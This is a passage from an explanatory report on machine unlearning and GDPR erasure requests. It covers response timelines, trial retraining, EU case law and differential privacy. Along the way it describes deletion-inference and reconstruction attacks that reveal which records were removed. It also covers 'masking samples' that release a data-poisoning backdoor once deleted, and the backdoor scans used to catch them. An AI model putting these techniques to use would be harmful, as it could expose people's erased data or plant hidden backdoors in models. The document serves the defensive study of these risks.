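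An overloaded operator may not qualify for the extension. In its *Right to erasure policy and procedure*, Newcastle-under-Lyme Borough Council interprets "number of requests" as the number from the same individual, which would exclude a large number of requests spread across many accounts. The council also reports the UK regulator's view that an extension is unlikely to be reasonable for a manifestly unfounded request, so suspicion alone is a weak reason for taking longer.

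California gives businesses 45 calendar days to respond to a deletion request. Section 7021 of the state's privacy regulations sets the timelines, and the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) still lists it in the edition dated 1 January 2026. The period starts on the day the business receives the request and includes the time spent verifying the requester's identity, according to the wording in Prighter's *Timelines for Responding to Requests to Delete, Requests to Correct*. A business can extend the period to 90 days if it gives its reasons within the first 45, according to the National Law Review.

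A trial removal fits easily within these periods, but a new baseline may not. If retraining took 12 hours instead of two, 99 random removals on one machine would take about 50 days. The operator would need several machines, or a baseline prepared before the request arrived. Scheduled updates add to the delay. With monthly updates and a five-day check, a request that just misses the cut-off could take 35 days to carry out, which is within California's limit but over the GDPR's initial month. Updates every two weeks would reduce the longest wait to 19 days.

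Marchant and colleagues treat erasing stored data and removing its influence from the model as separate tasks, and assume that erasing the data is the easy one. An operator that unlearns by retraining can delete the stored photographs at once and run the trial later, because retraining uses only the retain set. Gradient ascent and influence estimates need the requested records, so an operator that relies on them has to keep a copy until it has finished.

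Deleting the photographs early also makes a flag less effective. The operator can keep the old model in service while a reviewer looks at the request, but the next full training run will leave out the deleted photographs whatever the reviewer decides, even if they were masking samples.

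## The requester's privacy and legal right to erasure

Most checks that do not rely on retraining still use the photographs that patients have asked the company to forget. The operator has to run the model on each of these records to compute the uncertainty and disagreement scores, and a reviewer may also want to look at the photographs. A patient's request may therefore lead the company to examine a medical photograph more closely than it ever did before.

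### Keeping data to judge its removal

Building the baseline of random removals can also mean training new models on the records the requester wants removed. Suppose the clinic asks the operator to remove 400 of the 50,000 training photographs, and the operator then trains 99 comparison models, each without a random 400 photographs. On average, each of these models still trains on about 397 of the clinic's photographs.

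The operator can avoid this by preparing the baseline before any request arrives. It could also retrain once without the clinic's photographs, then measure how accuracy changes when it removes further random sets of 400 from the remaining 49,600. The results should vary by about as much as those of a baseline built from all 50,000.

The cumulative check keeps old data in use for longer, because a reference model from five years ago still reflects the data of everyone who has left since. If the operator compares only accuracy, it can delete the old model and keep just its answers on the held-out set. But it then cannot run new tests on that model, such as a scan for a backdoor that nobody suspected at the time.

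Screening also creates new personal data. To limit requests per account, or to notice that several small requests come from one source, the operator has to record who asked for what and when. An account number, a date and a count of records would be enough for a rate limit, and the operator could delete each entry once the limit no longer depends on it. Article 12(6) of the GDPR (reproduced in *CHAPTER III* by the CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection authority) lets an operator with reasonable doubts about a requester's identity ask for the information needed to confirm it. The article does not mention information about the requester's motives.

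### What two versions of a model reveal

Deleting a record can reveal what it contained. Suppose a service publishes the sum of its customers' ages, which is 4,000 before a deletion and 3,963 after it. Neither figure alone reveals anyone's age, but the difference shows that the person whose record was deleted was 37.

Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, define the risk for trained models as a game:

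1. The operator trains a model and gives the attacker two of the training records, A and B.
2. The attacker queries the model.
3. The operator picks A or B at random and retrains without it.
4. The attacker queries the new model and guesses which record is gone.

Guessing at random which of two records was deleted succeeds half the time. Choosing the record on which the model's loss has risen more works better. If the loss on A goes from 0.05 to 0.90 and the loss on B from 0.10 to 0.12, A is probably the deleted one.

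Gao and colleagues prove part of why this works, for models that minimize total loss on their training data. The new model minimizes total loss on the remaining records, so that loss cannot rise. The old model minimized total loss on all the records, so if the total loss on the remaining ones falls, the loss on the deleted one must rise by at least as much.

In experiments with full retraining on six small datasets, the method identified the deleted record every time for decision trees and 54% to 93% of the time for small neural networks. It also identified most of the deleted images when the researchers removed 100 at once from larger image classifiers, so combining requests gives each person only limited privacy protection.

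Some attackers can reconstruct deleted data without a list of candidates. Gao and colleagues deleted handwritten characters from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar stored example. They looked for inputs whose label had changed and combined them into a picture of the missing character. They reconstructed 40 of 100 deleted characters this way. Such a classifier stores its training examples, so the result is weak evidence about neural networks.

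Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, fine-tuned two larger language models, with about 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 texts, then repeated the training without 200 of them. They tested several detectors for telling the deleted texts from the retained ones. The two best detectors needed both the model from before the deletion and the one from after it. One measured the rise in loss on each text, and the other measured how closely the text's gradient aligned with the change in the model's weights. These two detectors had AUROCs between 0.9936 and 0.9999.

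An AUROC is computed over random pairs, so it is also the success rate in Gao and colleagues' game. Someone with both models and two candidates would pick the right one more than 99% of the time.

Searching a whole dataset for deleted data is less reliable when deletions are rare, just as most flagged attacks are false alarms when attacks are rare. Gulati and Wunder project that, with one deleted text for every 100 retained, only 36.5% to 79.3% of the texts flagged by the two best detectors would be deleted texts.

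This gives people some protection against a general search, but little against an employer who already suspects that a particular employee asked for deletion. A false match can also do harm if the employer acts on it.

Ordinary updates may not hide a deletion either. When Gulati and Wunder continued training the retrained models on 200 new texts, 91% to 95% of the average rise in loss on the deleted texts remained. They ran each experiment only three times, and a large model trained on billions of texts may change less when a few are removed.

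### Who may hold both models

A trial removal produces this kind of pair, with two models that differ by one person's or organisation's request. If the operator refuses the request, outsiders never see the second model, so the risk comes from staff, auditors and anyone who breaks in. Measuring the rise in loss took Gulati and Wunder 0.067 seconds per text on one GPU. At that speed, an insider with both models could score 50,000 candidate texts in under an hour.

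Few people need that access. A program can run the trial and pass on only the scores, which are all that most reviewers need. The operator can destroy each random-removal copy as soon as it has recorded the copy's deviation. If the request passes, the operator puts the new model into service and destroys the old one. If the operator refuses the request, it can delete the trial copy and retrain if the requester later wins a complaint. None of this helps once the operator has published the model's weights, because anyone may have kept the earlier version.

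The operator also has a reason to keep both models, since the difference between them is evidence that it did what the requester asked. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, measure this evidence for language models as

gap = the average of log p_original − log p_unlearned,

where each p is the probability that a model gives to the next word or word fragment in an answer about the deleted data. If the original model gives each one a probability of 50% and the new model gives it 5%, the gap is about 2.3. Eight of the 11 unlearning methods they tested produced a gap clear enough to serve as evidence. With four of those eight, an outsider who could query only the new model could also tell what it had unlearned.

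Under the proposed remedy, the operator drafts each answer with the original model and rejects drafts with a large gap. This hides the deletion from users and preserves the evidence. However, the operator has to keep the original model in daily use, and that model retains everything it learned from the deleted data. A requester who wanted the data's influence removed might not accept this as erasure.

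### What an acceptance or a refusal reveals

The operator's answer also reveals whether a photograph was in the training set. An immediate rejection for lack of a matching record shows that it was not, while an acceptance, or a later refusal based on the effect of removing it, shows that it was. Someone who submits a neighbour's photograph to the skin-mark company could learn that the neighbour had attended a skin clinic. The operator can prevent this by checking the requester's identity before looking for a match.

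An attacker can also learn from a refusal based on performance that the chosen records matter to the model, and could work out roughly where the threshold lies by sending several requests of different sizes. Article 12(4) still requires the operator to give its reasons within a month and to tell the person how to complain or go to court. The operator could explain why it considers a request abusive without publishing the measured deviation or the threshold, although a regulator reviewing the complaint would probably want to see both.

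### Whether lost accuracy can justify refusal

Article 17 gives people a right to the erasure of personal data "concerning him or her", so it excludes some of the requesters in earlier examples. An attacker who contributed pictures of traffic signs has no claim under it, and neither does a clinic acting for itself, although its patients may. A novelist may have to rely on copyright or a contract.

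The right also depends on one of several grounds. For example, the person may have withdrawn consent where the operator has no other legal basis, or the operator may no longer need the data. Even then, the right does not apply where processing is necessary for:

- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation or an official or public-interest task
- public health
- public-interest archiving, research or statistics, if erasure would probably prevent or seriously impair their aims
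- legal claims.

Model accuracy is not one of the listed exceptions to the right to erasure. A university might argue that removing the data would seriously impair its research, but it would need to show more than a 1-point loss in accuracy to be convincing. A company selling a commercial product would find it harder to use the research exception.

Accuracy could matter more when the operator relies on its "legitimate interests" instead of consent. A person can object to such processing, and the operator may continue only if it has compelling grounds that override the person's interests. The skin-mark company could argue that removing the patient's data would cause the model to miss cancers in other patients. If the company relied on consent and the patient withdraws it, that balancing does not apply. On this reading of the text, lost accuracy is rarely enough by itself to justify refusing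 erasure, though it may support another ground.

While the operator weighs an objection, the person can ask it to restrict use of their data. Under Article 18, the operator may then store the data but needs consent or a listed reason to do anything else with it. One listed reason is protecting another person's rights, which an operator might cite to justify a safety check.

Article 17 does not mention trained models. In a 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board advised regulators to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. If a model is anonymous, the right to erasure covers the stored photographs but not the model.

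### Abusive requests

Article 12(5) lets an operator refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", or charge a reasonable fee for them. It covers both erasure and access requests, and the operator must prove that a request meets that standard. A large performance deviation shows that removing the data would have a large effect, but does not show that the request is unfounded or excessive.

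The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what such proof involves in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026). A man in Austria subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and, 13 days later, asked for access to his data. The company refused, saying he routinely did this so that he could claim compensation, and he then claimed at least €1,000. On 19 March 2026, the court ruled that even a first access request can be excessive, but only in exceptional cases. The company has to show that the request does not serve the purpose of the right of access, and that the person intended to gain an advantage by artificially creating the conditions for obtaining it.

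The court listed circumstances that can help show this intention, such as whether the person had to provide the data, why they provided it, how soon the request followed and how they behaved. A record of similar requests to other companies counts only if other evidence supports it. An operator could ask the same questions about someone who uploads hundreds of photographs with stickers and soon afterwards asks to have only the correctly labelled ones deleted. These facts are much stronger evidence of intention than a fall in accuracy is.

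The ruling concerns access, but its reasoning probably extends to erasure, because Article 12(5) covers both and the court relied on a general principle that nobody may use EU law for abusive ends. The purpose test is harder to apply to erasure, though. The court said the purpose of access is to learn about the processing and check that it is lawful, which the man allegedly did not care about. Someone who requests erasure to damage a model, however, does want the data erased. The legal position of data strikers, who openly use deletion as bargaining power, is even less clear.

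The court confirmed that people can claim compensation when a company wrongly refuses them access to their data, and its reasoning also mentions refusals to erase data. They have to show that they suffered actual damage and that their own conduct was not the main cause of that damage.

The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, operators could reject access requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". An accompanying recital would require operators to establish the abuse only to a "reasonable level". The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) also describes this as a change to access requests, so the proposal would not clearly make erasure requests easier to refuse.

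Critics fear that the change would block legitimate uses of the law. Turki points out in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations on the final text can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In mid-November the changes were only a proposal, so the existing Article 12(5) still applied.

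### What each response does for the requester

An operator that has flagged a request can respond in several ways.

| Response | What the requester gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Nothing, unless a complaint succeeds | The operator needs a legal ground |
| Human review | A later decision | More people may see the data |
| Full retraining | Complete removal from the model | Masking samples still release their backdoor |
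| Removal of related suspect records as well | Complete removal, and more than they asked for | Honest records may go too |
| Release after a backdoor scan | Removal with no inquiry into motives | Scans miss some backdoors |

Full retraining is the best first response for most honest requesters because it fulfils the request and corrects any damage caused by an approximate method. Scanning the retrained model for backdoors then adds some protection against masking samples, and nobody has to examine the requester. However, the scans described earlier performed too poorly for an operator to rely on a clean result, especially for a medical model.

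Removing related records works well against a single attacker but can be unfair to honest contributors. If a clinic contributed 5,000 photographs and wants to withdraw 400, it may not want the operator to discard the other 4,600. If the operator instead removes every photograph that contains a sticker, it may also discard photographs from a clinic that uses stickers to show the size of a mark.

Human review takes longer but may be necessary before a refusal. Article 22 generally protects people from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal to erase someone's data could well be such a decision.

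### Limiting each record's influence during training

An operator could instead train the model with differential privacy, which guarantees a limit on how much any single record can affect the model. Adding or removing one training record can change the probability that training produces a model in any given set by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Operators usually achieve this by capping each record's gradient during training and adding random noise. The calculations below assume δ is zero.

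Gao and colleagues note that strong differential privacy provably prevents all their attacks. In their game, the training set without A and the one without B differ by two records, so the attacker can be right at most e^(2ε) / (1 + e^(2ε)) of the time. This limit is 55% when ε is 0.1, close to blind guessing, but 88% when ε is 1.

Such a model also meets the formal standard for approximate unlearning after one deletion, with the same ε and δ, even if the operator doesn't change it. The guarantee weakens with every further deletion. If the operator leaves the model unchanged, there is no second model to compare it with, but the GDPR's text does not settle whether doing so would count as erasure.

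For a group of k records, the factor grows to e^(kε). In the single-input attack described earlier, deleting at most 15 masking samples made the attack succeed every time. Suppose the operator retrains with ε = 0.1 and the model had a 1% chance of misclassifying the target before the deletion. Removing 15 records can raise that chance to 4.5% at most, because e^1.5 is about 4.5. The guarantee is useless with ε = 1, where the factor for 15 records is over 3 million, and for the clinic's 400 photographs with ε = 0.1, where the factor is e^40. The operator could treat all of a clinic's photographs as one record, but that would require much more noise.

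The noise makes the model less accurate, and according to Gao and colleagues, the loss is usually large unless the operator has more training data. Small groups are likely to suffer most. In the earlier example of five people who make up 2% of the population, the model is wrong about the group half the time without their records. With ε = 0.1, adding all five can cut that error rate only by a factor of e^0.5, to about 30%, whereas ordinary training cut it to zero. The model would therefore work poorly for the group even before anyone left. When all five leave, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.4 points, so all five requests would usually pass a check with the 0.70-point threshold.
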